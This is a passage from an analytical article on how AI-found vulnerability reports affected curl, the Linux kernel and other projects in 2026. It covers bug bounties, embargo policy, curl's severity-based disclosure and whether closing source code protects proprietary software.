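| Week to 20 March | No | HackerOne | 6 | Four not vulnerabilities, two undecided; less slop than before |
| Mid-April | No | HackerOne | One every 20 hours | 15 to 16% confirmed; slop gone |

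The January count, from *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, covers only sixteen days, and seven of the twenty reports arrived within sixteen hours, so it may overstate the usual rate. Even so, curl was receiving reports in early January, when it still paid for them, about as fast as during the April "avalanche". The two months differed greatly in how many of the reports were valid.

The number of reports seems to have depended more on HackerOne than on the reward. On GitHub, curl got about one report every three days. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026* that new reports came in as soon as the HackerOne form reopened, as if people had been waiting for it. By mid-March, no reporter had asked about the missing reward. Many people probably look through HackerOne for projects to examine and want to build a reputation there, which they can do without being paid.

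Curl's experience alone doesn't make it as easy to explain the change in quality. HackerOne was the same in January and April, and Stenberg said that it had introduced nothing important in between. Ending the bounty should have discouraged people who were guessing for money, but the tools also improved during those months. Early evidence didn't support the bounty explanation. On 4 February Stenberg posted that ending the bounty "may not make much difference", and by 12 February slop had reached the GitHub inbox too (*[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*). However, this was very soon after the bounty ended, and some of the people reporting may not have heard about it.

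### Projects that never paid or never used HackerOne

Comparing curl with other projects can separate explanations for the change that curl's experience alone can't. The Linux kernel is an especially useful comparison because its security team takes reports by email and pays no bounty, although outside companies sometimes reward people for kernel exploits.

| Explanation | What should happen at a project that never paid | What should happen at a project that never used HackerOne | What happened at the kernel |
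|---|---|---|---|
| Better tools | More accurate reports and less slop | The same | Accurate reports replaced slop |
| More people with the old tools | More reports, mostly slop | The same | This fits 2025 but not 2026 |
| The end of payments | No change | Less slop, but only if the project used to pay | Reports improved with no payments to end |
| New filters on HackerOne | No change unless it uses HackerOne | No change | Reports improved with no HackerOne filter |

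The kernel went from receiving slop to receiving mostly correct reports at about the same time as curl. Neither curl's decision about money nor anything HackerOne did could have caused the kernel's improvement. A shared cause is much more likely than separate causes that improved both projects' reports in the same few months.

Node.js's experience supports the same conclusion. The project tightened its HackerOne rules with the Signal requirement and later lost its bounty, but Collina was still getting 20 to 40 reports a week in August. If reporters had mainly wanted the money, he should have been getting far fewer.

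Projects that paid no bounties also received slop. After Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member said their project had never had a bounty but had seen a 600% increase in "these wonderful security reports", and asked what to do without a bounty to switch off. By Tarreau's account, the increase in the kernel's reports during 2025 was also slop.

Money and fame may still explain why curl received more slop than other projects. Before the surge, a reader replying to Kroah-Hartman's account, gregkh, on the kernel's social network suggested that the kernel received little slop because nothing there distorted people's incentives. Kroah-Hartman similarly wrote from that account that the kernel assigns 13 CVEs a day, so nobody wins "fame and fortune" with one. A curl CVE was much rarer, at least until 2026, and looked better on a CV.

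As bounties have disappeared, companies that sell AI scanners have gained a different incentive to look for flaws in famous programs, because finding them advertises the scanners. In *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, Stenberg linked to a post on Aisle's blog about finding six curl CVEs after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. Such competition gives companies a reason to search code that others have already searched. Their tools also have to work, because a company gains nothing by advertising flaws that the maintainers have rejected.

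The remaining explanations are better tools and more searchers, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. An outsider could start to do this for curl, which publishes its HackerOne reports after closing them, by counting the different people who submitted reports in early 2025 and early 2026. If the number of reporters rose as fast as the number of reports, most of the extra volume came from new people, while a much slower rise would mean that the same people were finding more.

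## Whether AI-found flaws should still be kept secret

If many people run similar tools on the same code, keeping a flaw secret may mainly hide it from users. Tarreau drew that conclusion in his reply to Stenberg's LinkedIn post. Elektroniktidningen quotes him as writing that maintainers were "progressively killing embargoes", because an embargo on a flaw that common tools can find only hides "something that can be published again the next day".

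He starts from the fact that anyone can run these tools. Two people who point them at the same code often find the same flaw within days, so when one of them reports it privately, an attacker may already have it. While the maintainers prepare a coordinated release, that attacker can use the flaw against people who have never heard of it. Without an embargo, the maintainers could release the fix as soon as it worked.

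On 29 April, Tarreau (2026) wrote that embargoes "now play against security" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on the public mailing list oss-security. He didn't think attackers needed the strongest models, since a determined person could run a small one several times and help it dig further. He wrote that bigger models were just faster, and that speed mattered only to defenders. It is doubtful that only defenders need speed, because an attacker who wants to use a flaw before the fix comes out also has to work quickly.

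### Who agreed with Tarreau

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, including OpenStack, which runs cloud data centres, had started the thread a day earlier. Stanley (2026) wrote that the projects already limited embargoes to 90 days and that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Alan Coopersmith (2026) replied, quoting Stanley as saying he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and give up on keeping it secret. Coopersmith added that the developers of the Linux kernel and of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that look up internet names, seemed to agree.

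Torvalds (2026) called AI-found bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" in *Linux 7.1-rc4*, his 17 May announcement of a test version of the kernel. He also pointed out that a private list makes duplicates worse, because reporters can't see what others have already sent. This would be a reason to handle reports in public even if no attacker used the tools.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, went further in June in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026). He wrote that maintainers used to owe reporters a quick answer and public credit in return for an insight that few others had, which reporters kept confidential until a fix was ready. He argued that neither the insight nor the confidentiality is worth much now that maintainers and attackers can both ask a language model. Days earlier, he had told colleagues that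 curl's plan to refuse reports in July went too far, but by the time he wrote the essay, he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best use of a maintainer's time.

In a footnote, Valsorda conceded that not everyone can run the best models yet, and guessed that open models would catch up in one to three months. Until then, an embargo could still keep many attackers from learning about a flaw that only the newest model can find.

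### How often people find the same flaw

The argument against embargoes depends on how often people find the same flaw independently. It matters most how often attackers find the same flaws as people who report them. Nobody can observe this directly, because attackers don't report what they find, so duplicate reports are the best available substitute.

Douglas Bagnall (2026) wrote in the thread that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. Clemens Lang of Red Hat had seen independent groups report the same flaw during an embargo. Kroah-Hartman, signing as greg k-h, said that the kernel team received duplicates within the few days it took to merge a fix. In one case, Hyunwoo Kim reported a flaw in the kernel's networking code, and Kuan-Ting Chen reported it independently nine hours later.

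About a third of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. That is a lot, but most were still reported only once. The true rate of rediscovery is probably higher, since some people who find a flaw never report it.

The risk of rediscovery also depends on the length of the embargo. If a third of flaws were found again during a 90-day embargo, at a steady rate, only about 3% would be found again in the first week. Discoveries probably cluster, for example after a new model is released, so the share in a busy week could be much higher. Still, the same duplicates could be a reason to reject a 90-day embargo but accept a 7-day one.

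A reporter posting as ROI AI (2026) thought people were exaggerating the overlap. The reporter had sent OpenStack a dozen issues, and Stanley hadn't called any of them a duplicate. If a third of OpenStack's flaws arrived more than once, the chance that a random dozen contained no duplicates would be less than 1%. OpenStack may get fewer duplicates than Samba, or Stanley may not have mentioned them.

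The HTTP/2 flaw in curl also counts against the idea that someone else will find and publish every AI-found flaw the next day. It apparently stayed secret for the whole four-week embargo, although many people were searching curl's code with AI tools.

### The case for embargoes

A fix in a project's own code protects users only once it reaches their machines. Distributors first have to adapt it to the versions their customers run, then test and package it. Stenberg also adapts fixes for curl's long-supported versions. Before the December release, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* counted 43 patches to adapt for three older branches. Red Hat argues that publishing a severe flaw before a patch is available lets attackers exploit systems while their users are defenceless.

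Even a day's warning can help. In November, *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) described how the security company Semgrep, Space Rogue's employer, used less than 24 hours' notice of a serious flaw to add protections to its product and prepare warnings for customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch. Space Rogue blamed the desire for publicity, which AI didn't create, though AI gives more companies something to publish.

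OpenAI's five-stage plan for AI-found flaws, from October, also lets some people learn of a flaw before others. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the plan lets maintainers decide who is told first.

Publishing a flaw also alerts attackers who hadn't looked for it. Anil Madhavapeddy maintains cohttp, a library for writing web programs in the OCaml language. In August someone privately told him of a path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor request files outside the folder a server is meant to share. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) wrote that he posted a proposed fix on GitHub so more people would check it. About ten minutes later, strangers' programs were trying path traversal on his website. Scanners do this to web servers all the time, so it may have been a coincidence, but he took it as a sign that attackers were watching public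 code automatically.

Madhavapeddy concluded that embargoes no longer work, because a rough hint is enough for an attacker. His AI agent, running the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, built a working attack in under a minute once he told it what kind of fault to look for. But that result is also a reason to keep the hint secret. He cites an older experiment by Fang and colleagues in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities with their CVE descriptions and 7% without them. Today's models would surely do better without a description, so the gap may be much smaller now.

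He also cites the average time between a patch and the first attack, which fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days, meaning attackers now tend to strike before the patch exists. That average includes only flaws that attackers used, so it doesn't measure how often secrecy protects the rest.

Valsorda's essay contains another reason for secrecy, though he doesn't present it as one. He thinks attackers probably find it as hard as maintainers do to tell which AI findings are real. If so, a maintainer who publicly confirms a vulnerability has done that work for them. For example, an attacker with Anthropic's list of 45 findings in curl would have had to work out which five were vulnerabilities, but curl now labels those five on GitHub.

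Tarreau himself compromises by removing unneeded details from the description of a fix, then merging it and making a release. This gets the fix out quickly without advertising the flaw, but distributors can also miss the fix. Someone in the thread who puts other projects' code into products complained about this. Kroah-Hartman, again posting as greg k-h, answered that projects would have to report security fixes to the EU from the end of 2027, which would give such people a feed to follow.

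Attackers can also recognise a quiet fix. In Kim's case, kernel developers fixed the flaw in public while telling only a closed group why it mattered. An outsider noticed the change, understood it and published an explanation, which ended the embargo. As AI makes it easier to inspect every change, maintainers can rely less on quiet fixes.

### What the kernel and Node.js changed

The Linux developers made their view a rule in May. Under the kernel's *Security bugs* guidance, anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public but must not post a reproducer, which could serve as a ready-made attack. The reporter should only mention that a reproducer exists, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

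They still allow embargoes. If a flaw isn't publicly known, they may hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Reporters who aren't sure whether a bug is a security problem should report it privately.

Node.js seems to have gone further. The OpenJS Foundation announced in its second-quarter review that the project had removed its embargo requirement for most patches. Node.js made the change mostly because of problems with testing, rather than because of duplicates or attackers. Developers could test a security fix only after the project restricted its test system to a small steering committee, which it did just before a release. Fixes written weeks or months earlier then failed their tests at the last minute.

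Now only the project's collaborators can see the test system, and they can test a fix on the day a report arrives. The change removed a delay that the embargo had caused, but it isn't evidence that the Node.js maintainers share Tarreau's view of secrecy, because most outsiders still can't watch the tests.

### curl's split by severity

curl's policy since 26 October lies between Tarreau's position and Red Hat's. People should post low- and medium-severity reports on GitHub, where anyone can read them. Under curl's disclosure policy, the team keeps high and critical ones on HackerOne and prepares the fixes in a private branch. It tells Linux distributors no more than seven days before the release.

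The split makes sense even though nobody knows how often attackers have already found a flaw. Keeping a trivial flaw secret takes the maintainers about as much work as keeping a severe one secret, but it protects users much less. Saving that work can therefore justify publishing a minor flaw even if no attacker knows about it yet. Publishing a severe flaw in the mistaken belief that attackers already know about it could do great harm, so the team keeps it secret for a few weeks in the hope that nobody else finds it. The kernel's rule depends instead on how someone found the flaw, which is a better guide to whether others know about it but doesn't indicate how much harm they could do.

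In a post supporting the change, Josh Bressers, who writes about open source security, described how secrecy makes maintainers' work harder. They have to remember who knows about which flaw, and they can't use their public test systems or ask the wider community to review a fix. Big companies employ whole teams for this work. However, Bressers (2026) admitted in *Dear Open Source Developers* that his predictions about public handling were speculation.

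Stenberg didn't expect each report to take less work in public, but he hoped more people would share it. He also wanted outsiders with AI tools to look for gaps in the fixes before a release instead of after it. He acknowledged that the policy gives attackers "a slightly longer window of opportunity", which he called unfortunate but unavoidable.

"Slightly" is probably fair for most of these flaws, since curl was already putting the fixes for minor ones in its public code without mentioning security. Attackers gain the explanation. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that every report with a possible security angle gets a label showing that the team still has to assess it. The team later replaces this label with "low", "medium" or "none", and outsiders can argue for a different verdict.

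But curl doesn't send a flaw's details to the CVE database until it releases the fix, so someone watching curl's GitHub pages can read about a vulnerability weeks before most users' security software warns them. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg planned to open draft advisories for at least thirteen vulnerabilities on the policy's first day, 44 days before the release due on 9 December.

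The policy also relies on people recognising a severe flaw. Stenberg says reporters almost never understate a problem, but the HTTP/2 flaw would usually just have crashed the program. Anthropic's report demonstrated the full attack, whereas a less thorough reporter might have seen only the crash and posted it on GitHub as a minor flaw.

### The first six weeks

Some early results are encouraging. In *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that the team could now turn a rejected vulnerability report into an ordinary bug report without moving it, and that newcomers could more easily find something to fix. He also saw more people reporting AI-found bugs without calling them vulnerabilities. The new policy may have encouraged this, but he didn't say so. He hasn't said whether duplicates have become rarer, as they should if Torvalds is right about private lists.

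No attack through a publicly handled curl flaw seems to have become known by 5 December. That is weak evidence that the policy is safe, because attackers would have little use for most of these flaws and might not be caught using one. It is even weaker evidence of what would happen if curl published severe flaws in the same way.

The team still has more reports than it can handle comfortably. In the week to 5 December, Anthropic's scanner sent another 25 findings, all rated low, and the maintainers postponed them until after the release.

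## Whether proprietary code is affected in the same way

Stenberg reportedly said in the same discussion that proprietary code is probably affected in the same way. His exact wording is uncertain because Elektroniktidningen's article on the thread and its summary on Slashdot both omit the remark. He was blunter on 6 October, when one of his slides for the Netnod meeting read "Going proprietary is no fix". The next slide read "Can you patch fast enough?", so he seems to think that companies gain more from fixing flaws quickly than from hiding their code.

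"In the same way" could mean that closed code contains as many undiscovered flaws as open code, that AI tools can find them, or that companies get as many reports from strangers as curl does. The first two could be true without the third, since a company could have thousands of hidden flaws and an excellent tool for finding them but get few reports from outsiders because they can't read its code.

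### What outsiders have to work with

A company can run an AI scanner on its own source code, just as curl's reporters do on curl's. Outsiders have less information. People who buy a closed program get only the processor instructions that a compiler produced from the source code, without the comments and usually without most of the names that the programmers chose. People who use a web service can only observe how it responds over the network. Source code sometimes leaks, but anyone who searched a leaked copy for bugs would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

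Compiled programs lack comments, which matters because the scanners that did so well on curl in 2025 compared the code with its comments. Searching a compiled program also takes more preparation, because the searcher needs a copy of it, perhaps a licence, and enough skill to check the tool's findings in the machine instructions. That would probably put off many of the newcomers who send most of curl's reports.

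When Stenberg wrote about Anthropic's list of 45 findings in curl, he thought other people with capable models would probably have found the same faults and reported them separately if curl hadn't asked for the scan. He could assume that only because anyone can download curl's source code.

The law may discourage reports too. Lennie (2026), in *Closed source also has similar problems*, told other LWN readers that closing code was pointless because an AI agent can use a disassembler, a program that turns machine instructions into readable form. A reader called nim-nim objected that publicly claiming a flaw in proprietary software carries more legal risk than claiming one in an open source project, because the company has expensive lawyers. Many companies now invite reports and promise not to sue, which lowers the risk, but an amateur may not know which companies do.

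### How well AI does without the source

AI tools can find serious flaws in closed systems. In March, Krebs on Security (2026), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that an AI agent called XBOW had found a critical Microsoft vulnerability, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, without access to the source code. XBOW is a penetration testing agent, which looks for weaknesses by attacking a system as an intruder would. Penetration testers usually attack running systems, so the case is better evidence about what AI can find by probing a service than by reading a compiled program.

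XBOW had also spent a year at or near the top of HackerOne's ranking of bug hunters. Many of the companies that pay for reports through HackerOne don't publish their code, so some outsiders with AI tools do report many flaws in closed systems. But XBOW is a specialised product with a company behind it, so its success doesn't show that a newcomer with a chatbot could do the same.

A second case came in November. *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reported that Benoît Sevens had used Claude to find a flaw in Outlook, Microsoft's email program. A specially made message file could cause Outlook to contact an attacker's server without the usual warning and reveal information that would let the attacker impersonate the user. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, so Sevens may have started from signs of an attack rather than from Outlook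 itself. If so, Claude's task was much easier than searching the whole program.

These are single cases, and nim-nim suggested why few others may be public. To prove that an AI tool works on compiled programs, someone has to publish an attack on a proprietary one, because sceptics could otherwise say that the model had seen the source code in training. Most people who could do this have reasons not to, so nim-nim expected the technique to work for some time before anybody proved it openly. That is plausible, but there would be just as little public proof if the technique worked badly.

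curl would make a good test. A researcher could give a model an old version twice, once as source code and once compiled, and count how many of the flaws that curl has since confirmed it found each time. The difference would show roughly how much protection a company gets from keeping its source private.

### Microsoft's fixes

Microsoft has the most useful figures of any proprietary vendor because it publishes a batch of security fixes on the second Tuesday of every month. Stenberg reports in his slides that the company released a "near-record" 167 fixes in spring 2026. That number was for April, according to Krebs on Security (2026), whose May article is probably also the source of his figures for Apple and Oracle.

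However, April's release is poor evidence that AI has had an effect. Microsoft told reporters that the release did "not reflect a significant increase in AI‑driven discoveries", according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. The company had credited one flaw to an Anthropic researcher who used Claude.

Microsoft's account changed within a month. In May, Microsoft (2026) wrote that its own AI tools had found many of that month's flaws, and that outside researchers working with AI had found others. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026) attributed 16 of them to MDASH, an AI system that Microsoft built to search its own software, but those were only 12 to 14% of the release, depending on which total is right. According to TechSpective (2026), Windows executive Pavan Davuluri said in July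 that AI was helping engineers find flaws that had been in the code for years, and told customers to expect more fixes in every release. Microsoft fixed 570 flaws five days later.

The table adds the other months. June's total comes from Krebs on Security's *A Record-Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026), and the autumn totals come from the same site's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The figure for August and September is the year's total minus the other months.

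| Microsoft release in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed | Higher count of the same release |
|---|---|---|
| April | 167 | 173 |
| May | At least 118 | More than 137 |
| June | Nearly 200 | |
| July | 570 | |
| August and September | About 1,350 together | |
| October | More than 1,400 | |
| November | 1,093 | 1,235 |

The higher count for November is from Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*. Counts differ because journalists and security companies disagree about which flaws to include in a release. In March, for example, Krebs left out nine browser flaws that Microsoft had patched earlier. The differences are too small to affect the trend.

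Microsoft had published 5,552 flaws for 2026 by 30 November, 4.7 times as many as in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026). That implies about 1,180 for the whole of 2025, or about 100 a month. Otto (2026), in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, described November's release as the second in a row to exceed the total of any previous year. By KBY's count, October's release did, but November's fell slightly short of the highest previous annual total.

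Microsoft's programmers can't have started writing ten times as many flaws, so most of these must be old ones that nobody had found or that the company hadn't published. The total would rise without any new discoveries if Microsoft had begun to announce flaws that it used to fix quietly, but the company credits AI with helping to find and fix so many, and that explanation fits the timing. The increase is strong evidence that closed code contained a great many undiscovered flaws and that AI can find them when it has the source.

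Comparing the number of flaws in closed and open code is much harder. By mid-November curl had confirmed one vulnerability in 2026 for every 2,200 lines of its code. At that rate, Microsoft's 5,552 vulnerabilities would correspond to about 12 million lines, and Windows alone is almost certainly several times larger than that. The totals don't show whether Microsoft has fewer flaws per line than curl, has many more left to find, or doesn't count the sort of trivial fault that curl gives a CVE.

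*Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that closed software is worse off. Open code has at least had outside reviewers, whereas almost nobody has examined the software inside many devices or the older protocols that companies still use. This seems likely for a neglected product from a small manufacturer. Windows has not been neglected in this way, since researchers have attacked it for decades without the source code.

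### Mostly minor flaws again

Like curl's, most of the extra flaws at Microsoft were less dangerous. In May, 16 of the 118 flaws in Krebs's count (about 14%) were critical, compared with 63 of 1,093 (about 6%) in November. Almost half of November's flaws let an attacker gain more privileges on a device, which is usually useful only to someone who already has access to it. Still, the number of critical flaws nearly quadrupled, so administrators had more urgent work too.

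Attackers don't seem to have benefited so far. KBY found that Microsoft had marked 21 of the 2026 flaws as exploited, compared with 23 the year before. Satnam Narang of Tenable, a company that helps customers track vulnerabilities, told CyberScoop in September that AI-assisted searching was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn’t finding more needles". That may be too dismissive, because Microsoft can mark only the attacks it knows about, and attackers might have exploited some of the flaws it fixed if they had found them first.

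### Apple and Oracle

The figures for Apple and Oracle are weaker. According to Stenberg's slides, Apple fixed at least 52 vulnerabilities, "up from 20". The 20 is an estimate by Chris Goettl, a vice president at the software company Ivanti, of how many flaws Apple fixes in an average iOS update. That average includes small updates that Apple issues between its main ones, such as an unscheduled update in November that fixed at least nine vulnerabilities. A large scheduled update would exceed the average in any year. Ivanti also reported that the May updates fixed between 25 and 52 flaws depending on the Apple system, so 52 is the top of the range.

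Apple had early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme letting selected organisations use the model for defence. Krebs mentions this alongside the fixes. This access makes a connection plausible but doesn't show that Mythos found any of the 52.

The slide gives no earlier figure for Oracle. The company's quarterly updates often contained several hundred fixes before 2026, so 450 doesn't by itself show a rise. The change in Oracle's schedule is more informative. At the end of April the company announced that it would fix critical flaws every month instead of every quarter, which Krebs attributes to Oracle's work with Glasswing. Oracle probably wouldn't have tripled its release dates unless it expected more urgent fixes or thought customers could no longer wait three months for them.

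Stenberg's slide also lists Firefox, Chrome and the Linux kernel. These show that large projects have had the same experience as curl, but they are not evidence about proprietary code, since Firefox and the kernel are open source and Google publishes most of the code in Chrome. Even Apple's totals include flaws in open source code, since at least four of those in Zero Day Initiative's *The June 2026 Apple Security Update Review* (2026) were in WebRTC, open source software for live audio and video in browsers.

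### Why fixes don't measure reports

Like glibc's advisories, these totals don't show how many reports came in. At Microsoft they are an even weaker guide to the number of reports, because a flaw that its engineers find with MDASH leads to a fix without anyone sending a report.

Microsoft decides when to run its own scanner and can slow it down if engineers fall behind, whereas outsiders decide when to search curl's code and how many reports to send. Microsoft can also hire more people or automate part of the work. It wrote in July that automation was helping it handle more potential vulnerabilities and review new ones faster.

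Flaws found internally can still be expensive to check. Stenberg's slides cite Contrast Security's figures for an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, some 400 times as much as the scan, before anybody fixed anything. Contrast has its own security products to sell, and a team could probably dismiss many findings in less than half an hour. But the example shows how a company could have curl's triage problem without receiving any outside reports.

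While the company can treat the $128,000 as a cost of doing business, volunteers may have to give something up. In April, LWN reported proposals to delete old code from the Linux kernel, including amateur radio protocols and several network drivers, as an alternative to dealing with AI-generated security reports. The developer who proposed removing the radio code explained that nobody had stepped up to help with the reports.

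Money seems to matter at least as much as whether the code is open. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, yet it had access to Mythos and fixed 271 flaws in a single release in April. Over the next few weeks, its updates fixed only three to five each, according to Ivanti, though that period is too short to show that the model had found nearly everything. Mozilla's case does show that an open source project with paid staff and early access to a strong model can find flaws in bulk before strangers report them, much as Microsoft does.

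### The argument for closing the source

Randall Rose argued in April on a mailing list of BLU (2026), a Boston group for Linux users, that hiding code makes its flaws harder for an attacker to find, even if it is full of them. Hostile AI agents can't read the closed part of a company's code, but the company can still check it with AI. With open source code, an attacker can run the same tool on the same files as the maintainer.

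This argument is sound but limited, because few products are entirely closed. Replying to Rose in *Is open source more secure at the current level of AI?*, Ritter (2026) wrote that he had seen inside several companies' nominally closed products, and that it was a mistake to think them "significantly insulated from open-source work". Stenberg described the same situation to his audience in October, with one layer of a company's own code on top of thirteen open components. The glibc flaw that reached Siemens's industrial controllers is an example, since attackers could read glibc even if Siemens kept all of its own code secret.

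The same flood of reports also affects proprietary software indirectly, because companies depend on volunteers to maintain the open-source components in their products. Microsoft can hire people to check what MDASH finds in Windows, but a vendor that builds curl into its product has to wait for curl's maintainers to fix a bug, or write and maintain its own fix.

### Cal.com

Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling meetings, closed its source in April after five years. Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, compared open source to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". He wrote that finding a flaw used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but anyone can now have an AI tool search a public codebase systematically. The company released a separate version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, under an open licence.

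Pumfleet also said that Cal.com had seen several AI security products, each of which found different vulnerabilities, so the company couldn't tell when its code was safe. This is consistent with the duplicates that curl and the kernel receive if the tools' findings overlap only in part. Many people would then find the same obvious flaws, and each tool would also find a few that the others miss. A company that had fixed everything its own scanner found would still be exposed to an attacker using a different one.

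The replies were mostly hostile. FOSS Force called the decision "security through obscurity", a term for relying on secrecy instead of sound design. The warning is fair for a company that stops looking for flaws once its code is hidden, but it doesn't show that hiding code is useless if the company keeps looking.

It's FOSS objected that Cal.com treated AI only as a tool for attackers, although defenders can use it too. It also said that the code Cal.com ran had already diverged from the public version, including the parts that handle logins and data. If so, attackers couldn't read the most sensitive code even before the announcement, and closing the rest removed less risk than Pumfleet suggested.

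LWN printed a sharper comparison by Can Artuc, who has worked on security tools for 20 years. In the same week, the open source project Apache ActiveMQ fixed a flaw within seven days after an Anthropic researcher found it with Claude. "One team shipped the patch. The other shipped the excuse," Artuc wrote. But he also mentioned that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the ActiveMQ flaw among those that attackers exploit. The quick fix evidently didn't reach everyone in time, which is the danger that worried Cal.com.

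Cal.com is also in a stronger position than a company like Microsoft, because customers use its hosted service over the web and outsiders don't get a compiled program to take apart. An attacker has to probe the service, which the company can watch for and block. Hiding the source therefore probably delays attackers longer than it would for a program that anyone can buy and examine. But outsiders who would have reported flaws can't read the code either, so Cal.com has to find those flaws itself.

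### NHS England

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, went further and told staff that all source code repositories must be private by default from 11 May, with public access only in exceptional cases, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). Patient Safety Learning reported that researchers with access to Mythos had warned NHS England of "pretty severe" vulnerabilities in open source software used across the NHS. One of those researchers said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

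If the flaws were in widely used components, that researcher is clearly right, because NHS England can't hide code that other people publish. Hiding its own code could help only with flaws in that code, and even there it acted late. Terence Eden, who used to lead the health service's work on open technology, wrote in his blog post *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) that people had already copied all the code. Old copies become less useful as programmers change the code, but slowly, since flaws in NHS software may survive for years, as curl's do.

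On 14 May the Government Digital Service and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued guidance that contradicted the decision without naming NHS England. In *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, they told public bodies to keep code open by default. They accepted that reading the source gives attackers an advantage and that AI may increase it, but judged it usually small compared with the effect of weak design and slow patching, since attackers can also probe running services or analyse compiled programs. They said a team that wants to close its code should name the attacker, explain what publication adds and describe a realistic path to harm.

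That is sensible advice for public bodies, which also want to reuse each other's code. But the departments cited only "user research" and gave no measurement of how small the advantage is. Its size could change as models improve, and could differ between a web service and a program that outsiders can download.

*Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026), written for OpenSSF, argues that a decision to close code because of one powerful model would be out of date within a single release cycle, because freely downloadable models are catching up so fast. In July the UK AI Security Institute found that the best of them matched the hacking ability of leading closed models from four or five months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025.

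Their conclusion doesn't follow from the shrinking gap alone. If far more people soon have a model as capable as Mythos, far more people will be able to search public code for flaws, which is a reason to hide it. The shrinking gap is a reason against closing code only if the same models find flaws nearly as well without the source. XBOW's discovery suggests they sometimes do, but one critical flaw can't show how often.
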